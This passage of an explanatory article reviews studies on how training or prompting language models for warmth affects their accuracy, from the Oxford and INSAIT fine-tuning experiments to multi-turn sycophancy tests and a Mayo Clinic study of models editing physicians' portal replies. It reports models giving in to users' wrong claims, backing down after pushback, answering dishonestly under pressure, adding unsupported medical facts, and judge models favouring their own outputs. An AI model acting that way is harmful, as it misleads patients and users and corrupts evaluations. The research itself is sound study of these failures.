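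But the way the team made the cold data counts against this explanation. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, with instructions to keep the information. Any errors or omissions it had introduced when writing the warm replies would probably have carried over to the cold ones, yet the cold models did not become less accurate. The reassurance, validation and friendly language were removed, so they more likely caused the harm.

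A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a reply that opens by calling a mistaken idea fascinating is less likely to then flatly contradict it. This could explain the reply about coughing, but the study did not test it.

The choice of conversations may also have contributed. The sorting program labelled a reply as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". ChatGPT also uses these phrases when it gives way to a user's correction, so the training data may have included many such replies. One answer from the warm Mistral-Small fits this pattern. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, it apologised for a "mix-up earlier", though there had been no earlier exchange, and thanked the user for the correction. It then named John Swinney instead of Alex Salmond. The choice of conversations can't be the whole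 explanation either, since the cold models learned from the same ones.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why warmth conflicts with honesty in language models, but they tested neither. The first is that models learn the conflict from human writing. People soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting their friends, so warm language and accommodating behaviour often occur together in the text that models first learn from. Training a model to use warm language could then also make it more accommodating. The second is that the conflict comes from training on human preferences. If people tend to choose a warm reply over a correct one, the model learns to do the same. Fine-tuning for warmth would strengthen either tendency.

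Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of people's choices between replies and scored how far each reply agreed with the user. In one collection, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The differences in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and in all three the two replies most often tied. People often favoured agreement where the user was right, which is harmless. Where the user made a false moral or personal claim, people in one collection favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured disagreement.

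These results weaken the idea that people generally teach models to flatter them. They don't refute it, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement, not warmth, and a small preference could still grow during training. The same team also trained a small Llama 3.2 model by reinforcement learning, with a model judge that rewarded values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than a version whose judge de-emphasized these values. The researchers chose the values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result shows that rewarding empathy can encourage sycophancy, but not that it usually does.

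Ibrahim told Dolan that the lesson is not that "warmth is bad". The paper suggests two remedies: rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. A medical developer could apply the second by adding training examples in which a patient is frightened and mistaken, and the reply both comforts the patient and corrects the mistake. Rewriting existing replies in a kinder tone, as Tsai and Chen did, will produce few such examples unless the original doctors disagreed with their patients.

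## The INSAIT experiments on warmth and on fine-tuning itself

Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on warm and cold rewrites of the same conversations, but not on ChatGPT's original replies. In October 2026 Shi and colleagues, most of them at the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, also trained small models on the original replies. This reduced accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. They conclude that most of the loss comes from distribution shift, the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, rather than from warmth itself.

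### Training on the original replies

Suppose a model scores 70% before warm training and 62% afterwards. Fine-tuning also changes the length, format and vocabulary of its replies, and any of these could have cost it the eight points. A second copy, trained on the same conversations with ChatGPT's replies left alone ("no-tone"), splits the loss in two:

original − warm = (original − no-tone) + (no-tone − warm)

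If the second copy scores 63%, fine-tuning itself cost seven points and the warm rewriting cost one.

Shi and colleagues used the same ShareGPT collection as the Oxford team and sorted it into the same six types. They took 2,667 conversations of each type because they had only that many of the rarest type, advice. After they removed broken conversations, 15,870 remained, about ten times as many as in the Oxford study. Besides the no-tone version, they made a warm one with the Oxford instructions and an adaptive one whose replies were direct on facts, mathematics and code, firm with mistaken claims, professional on medicine and law, and warm on personal problems.

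The INSAIT researchers trained three models of about 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 (2024), Qwen3 (2025) and a 2025 DeepSeek-R1 model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three knowledge tests that both studies used. It also shows the two parts of the change, in percentage points.

| Model | Test | Original | No-tone | Warm | Change from fine-tuning | Change from warmth |
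|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 | −2 | −1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 | −2 | −4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 | −9 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 | −3 | −1 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 | −5 | −4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 | −9 | +3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 | −10 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 | −14 | +9 |
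| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 | −3 | +1 |

Training on the original replies lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, and the warm models scored 0.4 points higher than the no-tone ones. On MedQA, warmth changed scores by only one point either way. With 500 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about four points, so these small differences could easily be due to chance.

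The full set of 11 tests supports the same conclusion. Excluding the empathy test, the warm model beat the no-tone model in 16 of 30 comparisons, lost in 11 and tied in 3.

Warm training changed the tone. GPT-4o rated the models' replies to counselling questions from CounselBench for empathy on a five-point scale. The warm models scored 4.00 to 4.49, the original models 3.47 to 3.95, and the no-tone models 3.04 to 3.25. Training on ordinary ChatGPT replies, as the no-tone models were, therefore made all three models less empathetic as well as generally less accurate.

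### What the tests could have missed

Shi and colleagues tested models on MedQA and TruthfulQA with multiple-choice questions, where a warm tone has little chance to introduce errors. In the Oxford study, training Mistral-Small for warmth left its multiple-choice score unchanged but sharply reduced its accuracy on open-ended questions.

The INSAIT tests included one open-ended medical test, Medical-o1, which has 700 reasoning questions. GPT-4o checked each final answer against a reference. The no-tone models scored 42%, 37% and 37%, and the warm ones scored 41%, 35% and 37%. The multiple-choice format of the other tests is therefore probably not the only reason warmth had so little effect.

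The test instructions may have hidden some of the effect of fine-tuning. The original Llama's scores in the fine-tuning tables nearly all match its scores under a system prompt that forbids "emotional language, pleasantries, or supportive commentary". The trained models probably received the same prompt, which would have discouraged the style they had learned. The exception is MedQA, where the original Llama scored 55% in the prompting experiment and 59% in the fine-tuning one. This unexplained gap is larger than any effect of warmth on MedQA in the table.

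The sycophancy test could detect almost no increase in sycophancy from warm training, because the three original models already sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time. Each prompt introduces a user with a stated view on philosophy, politics or language research, then asks the model to choose an answer. The test also measures agreement with opinions, whereas the Oxford users stated wrong answers to factual questions.

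Accuracy scores also miss some invented facts. In one printed example, a student asks which charity was founded in 1961 after a newspaper article called "The Forgotten Prisoners". An adaptive DeepSeek model correctly answers Amnesty International, but gives the wrong date for the article and wrongly says it was about internment in Northern Ireland. A test that checks only the final answer would mark this reply as correct.

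### Why ordinary fine-tuning causes forgetting

A model can lose abilities when it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites evidence that models forget more the further training moves them from their original behaviour. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

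KL = Σ P(word) log [P(word) / P₀(word)]

P₀ is the original model's probability for each possible next word, and P is the trained model's. If the original gives "No" 90% and "Well" 10%, and the trained model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.51. If both models give the same probabilities, the divergence is zero.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the damage to words in the training examples that appear where the model is nearly certain of a different word. Each of these words adds a lot to the loss and causes a large change in the weights. When the researchers left them out of the loss, forgetting almost disappeared.

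Training on neutral replies can do harm partly because ChatGPT's choice of words will often differ from Llama's or Qwen's, whatever the tone. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because the model learns from replies it has recently written itself. The ShareGPT replies were also old, from the ChatGPT of 2023 or earlier, so some of the loss may come from newer models learning to imitate an older one. The DeepSeek model, which normally reasons at length before answering, lost the most. Its score on school mathematics fell from 82% to 55% after no-tone training, perhaps because ChatGPT's replies contain no such reasoning.

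How much a model forgets also depends on the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and fewer examples per update, it scored only 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on a set of older abilities. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with essentially no forgetting on a task where earlier researchers had reported severe losses. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's text therefore does not necessarily cause forgetting.

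Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in older abilities. A training run that adds 20 points of empathy and loses 5 of accuracy would then beat one that adds 22 and loses 12. They also describe a stricter rule, which is to choose the largest gain among settings that keep the loss within a fixed limit. The stricter rule suits medicine better because a more empathetic tone doesn't compensate for a wrong dose.

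### Training examples matched to the task

If training on conversations unlike the test questions causes the damage, training on similar questions should cause less. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 questions from ten datasets, including 500 each from the training sets of MedQA and Medical-o1 and 800 from people seeking mental health support. GPT-4o answered every question twice, once warmly and once in a tone that depended on the dataset. In the second set of answers, it responded professionally to medical and safety questions, warmly to counselling questions, and firmly to questions containing a mistaken claim.

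The scores in the table are percentages, except for empathy, which GPT-4o again rated out of five. MASK measures honesty under pressure. A typical item is a request for a persuasive article claiming that the moon landings were staged, and the score depends on whether the reply contradicts the model's answer to a separate question about its beliefs.

| Model and version | MedQA | Medical-o1 | Honesty (MASK) | Empathy |
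|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59 | 43 | 50 | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, warm | 59 | 47 | 27 | 3.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive | 55 | 46 | 42 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 66 | 49 | 31 | 3.95 |
| Qwen3 8B, warm | 68 | 43 | 22 | 3.56 |
| Qwen3 8B, adaptive | 64 | 45 | 51 | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, original | 68 | 47 | 68 | 3.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, warm | 66 | 46 | 55 | 3.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, adaptive | 64 | 48 | 62 | 3.58 |

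The warm models scored within two points of the originals on MedQA. Training on similar questions can't fully explain this, because the warm models also scored within three points of the originals on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which supplied no training examples. Shi and colleagues take this as support for the distribution shift explanation.

However, the matched training was also much shorter. It took about 150 updates (4,803 examples at 32 per update), compared with about 500 for the ShareGPT conversations. The models' tone also changed less. Warm training on ShareGPT had raised Llama's empathy by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94, but the matched training raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09 and made Qwen3 less empathetic. The shorter training or the lower warmth, rather than the better-matched examples, may therefore have preserved accuracy.

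This experiment also has no neutral version, so the subtraction used for the ShareGPT results can't be repeated here. The nearest substitute is the adaptive version, which used the same questions and settings. On honesty, the warm models scored 15, 29 and 7 points lower than the adaptive ones, and 23, 9 and 13 points lower than the originals. MASK has only 125 items, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The results still suggest that tone can matter, although training on the firm answers in the adaptive data may have directly improved honesty.

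On medical examination questions, models with the adaptive tone scored two to four points below both the original and warm models. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that assigning one tone to a whole dataset is crude. A frightened patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together needs a professional answer and some comfort in the same message.

### A trial of reinforcement learning

In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, with rewards for empathy. The model wrote eight replies to each of 3,000 emotional messages, and another language model scored three qualities: understanding the user's feelings, expressing warmth and addressing the unspoken need. The main reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores:

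reward = 3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

A reply that scores 1, 1 and 0.25 receives 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.75. Sounding very kind therefore can't make up for ignoring what the patient needs.

Empathy on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92. MedQA accuracy rose from 61% to 63% and Medical-o1 fell from 36% to 35%, changes small enough to be chance. TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about six points. The model learned from its own replies, which should limit forgetting, so the small changes on medicine are unsurprising. But this was a single run without a neutral comparison, so it can't show whether the reward for empathy caused the losses.

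### Emotional wording and medical reasoning

Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to test models on messages that combine a factual question with a feeling. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their datasets and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, which made eight versions of each question and 13,312 messages in total. One mathematics problem about typing speed ends with the user describing a despair they can't escape.

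They tested the original Llama and DeepSeek models and the versions trained on the task-matched examples. Accuracy on Medical-o1 fell in five of these six cases. The original Llama dropped from 43% to 29%, and the other four losses were between four and six points. The adaptive DeepSeek improved from 44% to 47%. Each figure comes from the same 100 medical questions, so only the original Llama's drop is clearly more than noise.

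Almost all of that drop came from messages where the emotion followed the question. Llama scored 42% when the emotional sentence came first and 17% when it came last. In some cases, it directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. The test counts this as an error, but a nurse might also respond to a patient's despair before the medical question, and a safe reply would address both.

Training for warmth did not make the models more sensitive to emotion here. The warm Llama lost four points, while the original lost 14. The Oxford team had found the opposite with the same base model, whose warm version lost far more accuracy than the original when users sounded sad. But INSAIT's warm Llama was trained on Medical-o1 questions and was barely warmer than the original. EMOFACT would have tested the Oxford result more closely if it had included the models trained on warm ShareGPT replies.

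### Weighing the two studies

The strongest evidence against the INSAIT explanation is the Oxford cold training, which also used ShareGPT conversations and mostly did not reduce accuracy. Shi and colleagues do not discuss this result. The two experiments nevertheless used different models and settings:

| | Oxford | INSAIT, ShareGPT | INSAIT, task-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,617 conversations | 15,870 conversations | 4,803 questions |
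| Comparison for tone | Cold rewrites | Original replies | Adaptive tone only |
| Models with that comparison | Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o | Three 8B models | Three 8B models |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Examples per update | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Approximate updates | 200 to 460 | 500 | 150 |
| MedQA answers | Open | Multiple choice | Multiple choice |

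The Oxford settings apply to the models trained with LoRA, since GPT-4o was fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. The number of updates there depends on whether each conversation or each reply counted as an example.

The ShareGPT training at INSAIT used twice the learning rate, twice as many examples per update and at least as many updates. According to Joshi and colleagues' findings, those settings carry a higher risk of forgetting. Model size may also matter. The only 8-billion-parameter Oxford model lost the most general knowledge, and all the Oxford cold models were larger.

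Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both teams trained to be warm. On plain questions, the Oxford version was only 0.3 points less accurate than the original, averaged over four tests. The INSAIT version lost six points on the three tests in the first table, but the no-tone version also lost more than four points. Both results suggest that warmth has little effect on this model when the question is plain. Its large losses in the Oxford experiments came when users were sad, a condition under which INSAIT's ShareGPT-trained models were not tested.

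The INSAIT study therefore shows that fine-tuning a small model on ordinary chat can lower its accuracy by several points, even if the model becomes no warmer. A developer who compares a warm model only with the original will blame warmth for some of that loss. The Oxford study shows that the style of the training replies clearly affected accuracy in three larger models. It can't rule out that the direct style of the cold replies protected the models trained on them from some forgetting. The INSAIT evidence covers only small models and mostly plain questions, so it is too narrow to support the claim that warmth is not the root cause.

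One experiment could settle most of this. A team would train Llama 3.1 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same conversations, with four sets of replies: ChatGPT's originals, and warm, cold and neutral rewrites by a single other model. The neutral rewrites would help separate the effect of tone from the effect of changing which model wrote the replies. The team would train each version for the same number of updates, once with the Oxford settings and once with INSAIT's, and repeat the runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

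In the test, every version would answer each medical question both as multiple choice and as an open question, with no prompt forbidding warmth. Some users would sound sad, some would state a wrong answer, and some would do both. If distribution shift is the main cause, the neutral models should lose about as much accuracy as the warm ones in every condition. If warmth is the main cause, the neutral models should stay about as accurate as the originals and the warm ones should be less accurate, most of all with sad and mistaken users.

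### Eight system prompts on two models

Shi and colleagues also tested tone using system prompts alone, with no training, on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. Four of their eight prompts form a scale from no emotional language to extreme compassion. The "global warmth" prompt uses the Oxford instructions to write like a close friend in every reply. The last three prompts make warmth conditional. Under "selective empathy", for example, the model is told to answer factual questions clearly and concisely, and to add a sentence or two of acknowledgement when the user is struggling.

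| System prompt | GPT-4o mini: MedQA | Medical-o1 | Empathy | Llama 3.1 8B: MedQA | Medical-o1 | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.756 | 0.609 | 3.67 | 0.550 | 0.434 | 3.47 |
| Light empathy | 0.762 | 0.611 | 3.91 | 0.560 | 0.439 | 3.75 |
| Moderate empathy | 0.752 | 0.636 | 4.18 | 0.530 | 0.396 | 4.04 |
| Extreme empathy | 0.744 | 0.621 | 4.73 | 0.516 | 0.337 | 4.69 |
| Global warmth | 0.732 | 0.633 | 4.34 | 0.426 | 0.217 | 4.67 |
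| Selective empathy | 0.762 | 0.619 | 3.35 | 0.618 | 0.460 | 3.64 |
| Accuracy first | 0.766 | 0.614 | 3.79 | 0.586 | 0.467 | 3.78 |
| Warmth with guardrails | 0.766 | 0.617 | 3.79 | 0.614 | 0.450 | 3.77 |

The global warmth prompt halved Llama's score for open medical reasoning, from 0.434 to 0.217, and cut its MedQA score by 12 points. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini lost only two points on MedQA and gained two on Medical-o1. Its TriviaQA score fell from 0.732 to 0.620, but that test requires an exact match, so some correct answers in chattier wording may have counted as wrong.

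For Llama, the prompt was much worse than fine-tuning. The model trained on warm ShareGPT replies lost three points on MedQA and two on Medical-o1, though it was somewhat less empathetic than the prompted one, at 4.28. The Oxford team had found prompting safer than fine-tuning, but only tested prompts on models of 32 billion parameters or more. Small models may perform badly when given a long list of style instructions. Llama 3.1 8B may also be unusually easy to influence. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, its sycophancy correlated strongly (0.87) with the agreeableness of its assigned persona, while GPT-OSS 20B tended to become less sycophantic as the persona became more agreeable.

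The selective prompt preserved factual accuracy in both models. Llama's MedQA score rose to 0.618, and GPT-4o mini had its best TriviaQA score, 0.746. But on counselling questions, GPT-4o mini was less empathetic than with the minimal prompt. Shi and colleagues suspect that it followed the instruction not to add "unnecessary warmth" too literally. The accuracy-first prompt avoided this and made both models slightly more accurate on both medical tests. It also raised their empathy scores by 0.1 and 0.3 points, compared with more than one point for the extreme prompt.

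### Newer models and persistent users

All the models in the Oxford and INSAIT experiments date from 2024 or 2025. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used prompts rather than training, and scored sycophancy separately from empathy. For example, if a user has just been humiliated for believing the Earth is flat, agreeing with them is sycophantic, while lecturing them about physics and ignoring the humiliation fails on empathy. A good reply says the Earth is round and acknowledges that being mocked hurts.

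In each of 500 scenarios, another model played a user who sent five messages and adapted them to the replies, often repeating a request or pushing back. A model judge then assessed the whole conversation. With an ordinary prompt, the eight models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test it. Seven of them failed on empathy in at most 5.5% of the scenarios designed to test empathy. Newer models are therefore still prone to giving in to users, even without special training for warmth.

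A prompt that put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy in every model, but made their replies colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its empathy failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and empathy failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. The accuracy-first prompt in the INSAIT study did not make replies colder, perhaps because it also asked for warmth where appropriate.

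Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four of the models. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra, with no increase in empathy failures. They had tuned the prompt to the judge's scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The scenarios cover everyday life and don't measure medical knowledge. Health shares one of the six categories with finance and law.

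In these conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply. The Oxford and INSAIT accuracy tests score only answers to single messages, so they would miss a model that corrects a patient once and then backs down. This matters more for a chatbot that a worried patient can keep questioning than for a drafted reply to one portal message.

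## The Mayo Clinic test of editing physicians' replies for empathy

A model that edits a physician's reply only has to change the wording while keeping the medical content. It doesn't have to decide whether a worried patient is right, because the physician has already answered. In January 2026, Luo and colleagues reported how well four models did this when prompted, without extra training. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept 92% of the medical facts in the physicians' replies, and 91% of the facts in its edited versions came from the physician. The other three models lost about a fifth of the facts, and 21% to 25% of the facts in their edits were new. Language models used as judges rated almost all the edited replies more empathetic than the originals.

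### Messages from men with prostate cancer

The test used 163 messages that prostate cancer patients had sent through the Mayo Clinic's portal, each with the physician's reply. The team had collected messages from the same portal for *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024), by Luo and four co-authors, which covered men whose prostates were removed between December 2018 and October 2023. People removed the identifying details by hand, which is one reason the dataset is small. The patients' messages averaged 82 words and the physicians' replies 66.

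About 91% of the questions needed information from the patient's own record. For example, only someone who has seen a man's latest blood test result can tell him whether it is good news. The editing models received only the question and the physician's reply, which was enough to change the tone, but anything they added about the patient's case was a guess.

The four editing models were Mistral 7B (2023), Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Qwen3 14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025). All ran inside the Mayo Clinic's secure systems. Luo and colleagues conclude that size made little difference among the three open models, but these range only from 7 to 14 billion parameters. One of their supplementary tables also lists Llama as the 70-billion-parameter version, which conflicts with the rest of the paper.

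### What two urologists objected to

The simple prompt asked only for a more empathetic version of each reply with the same meaning and writing style. Two Mayo Clinic urologists, who did not see any automatic scores, read the 163 replies that Llama had edited with this prompt. They flagged 32, about one in five, for possible fabrications or clinical mistakes.

Luo and colleagues used an expert's review of such edits to write the refined prompt, which bans each kind of error. The table also shows how many of the 32 problems their automatic fact check (described below) detected.

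| Problem in the edited reply | Edits | Found by the fact check | Matching rule in the refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New follow-up recommendation | 13 | 12 | Add no follow-up or next step that the physician didn't give |
| Clinical assumption or speculation | 7 | 7 | Make no assumption or diagnosis that isn't in the original |
| Clinical inaccuracy | 4 | 3 | Introduce no medical facts that the physician didn't state |
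| Unnecessary advice | 4 | 4 | Add no advice, warnings or treatment instructions |
| Unnecessary doubt or fear | 2 | 2 | Use no alarming language |
| False reassurance | 2 | 1 | Add no false reassurance or overconfidence |

The most common problem was an unrequested follow-up, such as an invitation to book an appointment. This sounds caring, but it can worry the patient and take up a clinic slot the physician saw no need for. The refined prompt therefore instructs the model to express empathy through tone and acknowledgement, "not through added medical content", and to make changes only where the tone needs them.

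The urologists did not review the other three models' edits or any edits made with the refined prompt. They also did not rate the physicians' original replies in the same way, so some of the 32 objections may concern statements that were already in those replies.

### Counting the facts kept and added

Luo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check every model's fidelity automatically. It splits the physician's original reply and the edited version into medical facts, leaving out emotional support, such as "I'm here to help", and acknowledgements of symptoms the patient has reported. It then marks whether or not the other text fully supports each fact. Fact-recall is the share of the physician's facts that the edit supports, and fact-precision is the share of the edit's facts that the physician's reply supports.

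Suppose a physician writes, "The catheter comes out on Friday. Drink plenty of water and don't take ibuprofen. Some blood in the urine is normal for two weeks." This hypothetical reply contains five facts: the removal on Friday, the water, the ibuprofen, the blood, and how long the blood may last. A model returns this:

"I know the catheter has been uncomfortable. It will come out on Friday. Until then, please drink plenty of water and avoid ibuprofen. Some blood in the urine is normal, but please call us if you see clots or develop a fever."

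The edit omits the two weeks, so it keeps four of the original's five facts, and recall is 4/5, or 0.80. The checker might count seven facts in the edit. The original supports five of them, because the edit states the removal and its date separately. It doesn't support the advice about clots or the advice about fever, so precision is 5/7, or 0.71. F1, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is 0.75.

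The score depends on how finely the checker divides the text. If it counted the clots and the fever as one fact, precision would be 5/6, or 0.83.

This is a practical problem because models divide texts into facts very differently. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four models split 2,168 clinical notes into facts. On hospital discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B produced 0.60. Scores from two studies that use different checkers are therefore hard to compare.

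Luo and colleagues say they chose Gemini because *FactEHR* found it more accurate than the alternatives. But in *FactEHR*, GPT-4o and o1-mini scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on all four types of note, and Munnangi and colleagues chose GPT-4o to check whether texts supported the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer and may well be better than the version they tested, but *FactEHR* offers no evidence for that.

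### How often the checker was right

Two machine learning researchers reviewed the facts that the checker had marked as lost or added in Llama's edits. They confirmed 139 of the 191 marked as lost (73%) and 219 of the 262 marked as added (84%). Many of the checker's errors came from treating a rewording as a change when the meaning was the same.

The automatic scores therefore overstate the errors. Counting only the confirmed cases, Llama lost 15% of the physicians' facts instead of 20%, and 18% of the facts in its edits were additions instead of 21%. These figures assume that the checker missed no errors. The researchers' review could not test that assumption because it covered only the facts already marked.

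The comparison with the urologists partly tests what the checker misses. It picked up 29 of the 32 problems (91%), but that figure is generous because a problem counted as found if any marked fact from the same reply fell into the same category. One of the three misses was a clinical inaccuracy. Another was false reassurance, which the method is poorly designed to catch because a sentence such as "You're going to be fine" can look like emotional support, which the checker leaves out of its list of facts.

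Most of the additions did not trouble the urologists. The 219 confirmed additions average more than one per edited reply, yet the urologists objected to only a fifth of the replies. Low precision suggests that a physician needs to read the edit carefully, but it does not measure the number of medical errors.

### Gemini and the open models

The checker counted 934 facts in the 163 original replies. The table shows what happened to those facts when each model edited the replies with the simple prompt.

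| Editing model | Original facts kept | Facts in the edits | Unsupported facts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 1,194 | 113 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 743 | 1,230 | 260 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 732 | 1,373 | 320 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 744 | 1,429 | 355 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Gemini's F1 score was 0.91, and the open models scored between 0.77 and 0.79. The average reply had nearly six facts, so the open models lost more than one fact per reply and added about two. Gemini lost or added a fact in only about every second reply.

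Gemini's lead is less certain because Gemini was also the checker. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight newer models answered 620 questions from practising clinicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a later model in the same line as the Mayo checker, ranked its own answers 1.24 places higher. It also scored them 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale than the other judges did, the largest such difference of the eight.

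Asking for a yes or no on each fact, instead of an overall score, leaves less room for this bias but doesn't remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained a comma. The judges' tendency to pass their own failed outputs was mostly small on these criteria, and statistically clear in only two judges. It was much stronger in a test on computer code. On a medical chat benchmark with human-written criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, although it affected criteria about accuracy less than those about communication.

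Pombal and colleagues did not test any Gemini model, and neither study tested a model checking edits against a source text, so the size of the bias in the Mayo results is unknown. Some of Gemini's lead is probably real, since its edits contained the fewest facts in total, and counting facts leaves less room for bias than judging whether they are supported. But the researchers and the urologists checked only Llama's edits by hand, so nobody would have noticed if Gemini had missed some of its own additions. A second checker from another company, or a urologist's review of Gemini's edits, would have settled this.

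### Additions to short replies

Edits of short replies were the least faithful. Luo and colleagues divided the replies into three groups by length and compared the shortest (under 231 characters) with the longest (over 393). The open models' precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on the shortest replies. Mistral had the largest drop, from 0.88 on the longest replies to 0.65 on the shortest. Gemini's precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 in every group.

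The paper suggests that the models treat a brief reply as incomplete and try to fill the gaps. This is plausible, but short replies would also have lower precision if a model added the same number of unsupported facts to every reply. With one added fact, a reply that originally had two facts would have a precision of 2/3, or 0.67, and one that had ten would have 10/11, or 0.91. The published averages don't show whether the open models added more facts to short replies or the same number.

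About a third of the content in Mistral's version of a short reply did not come from the physician. Short replies are common on patient portals and are the ones that most need a kinder tone. A hospital using an open model could require a closer check of these edits, or compare the number of facts before and after editing.

That comparison would need care, because extra facts are not always new information. For replies under 200 characters, Gemini's edits contained 1.45 times as many facts as the originals, but at least 90% of the facts in its edits of short replies had support. Gemini had mostly restated or split up what the physician wrote, as in the edit that mentions the catheter's removal and the date separately.

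### Asking for more empathy

Luo and colleagues tested whether a warmer tone reduces fidelity by changing one phrase in the simple prompt, so that Gemini edited the replies to be "Empathic", "High Empathic" or "Extreme Empathic". As the requested empathy increased, recall stayed about the same, but precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and then to 0.78. The average number of facts in the edit for each fact in the original rose from 1.45 to 2.24 and then to 2.41.

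Prompting for stronger empathy therefore added material but removed little of what the physician had said. Most of the loss came with the first step, from ordinary to high empathy. Gemini's precision with the extreme prompt was about the same as Llama's with the ordinary one.

This is the clearest evidence in the study of a trade-off between empathy and fidelity, because the model, the replies and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Perhaps a model asked for extreme empathy soon runs out of ways to acknowledge a feeling and starts to offer explanations, advice and follow-up instead. These are the additions the urologists had objected to most often in Llama's edits.

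Luo and colleagues don't report how much more empathetic readers or judges found the stronger versions, so we can't weigh the gain in empathy against the loss of fidelity. They also didn't combine the stronger wording with the refined prompt's rules. A prompt that asks for high empathy and bans new medical content might avoid most of the loss.

### How empathetic the edits were

Luo and colleagues measured empathy with two model judges, Qwen3 and Llama 3, which compared pairs of replies and could declare a tie. Both judges chose the edited reply over the physician's in more than 90% of pairs, regardless of which model and prompt produced the edit. The refined prompt's rules therefore did little to reduce the edited replies' advantage in empathy over the physicians' own wording.

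The original and edited replies usually tied when the physician had already written with empathy and the model could add only a phrase such as "I understand your concerns". In a few cases the physician's version won, either because it was long and personal or because the model had removed a personal detail, such as a reference to an earlier conversation. A rule to keep such details would be easy to add to the prompt.

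Comparisons between the simple and refined prompts were less consistent. The table gives the percentage of pairs, rounded to whole numbers, in which each judge found one version more empathetic. Most of the remaining pairs were ties.

| Editing model | Qwen3 judge: simple | Qwen3 judge: refined | Llama 3 judge: simple | Llama 3 judge: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 9 | 96 | 4 |
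| Mistral 7B | 18 | 25 | 75 | 24 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56 | 3 | 97 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 28 | 65 | 28 |

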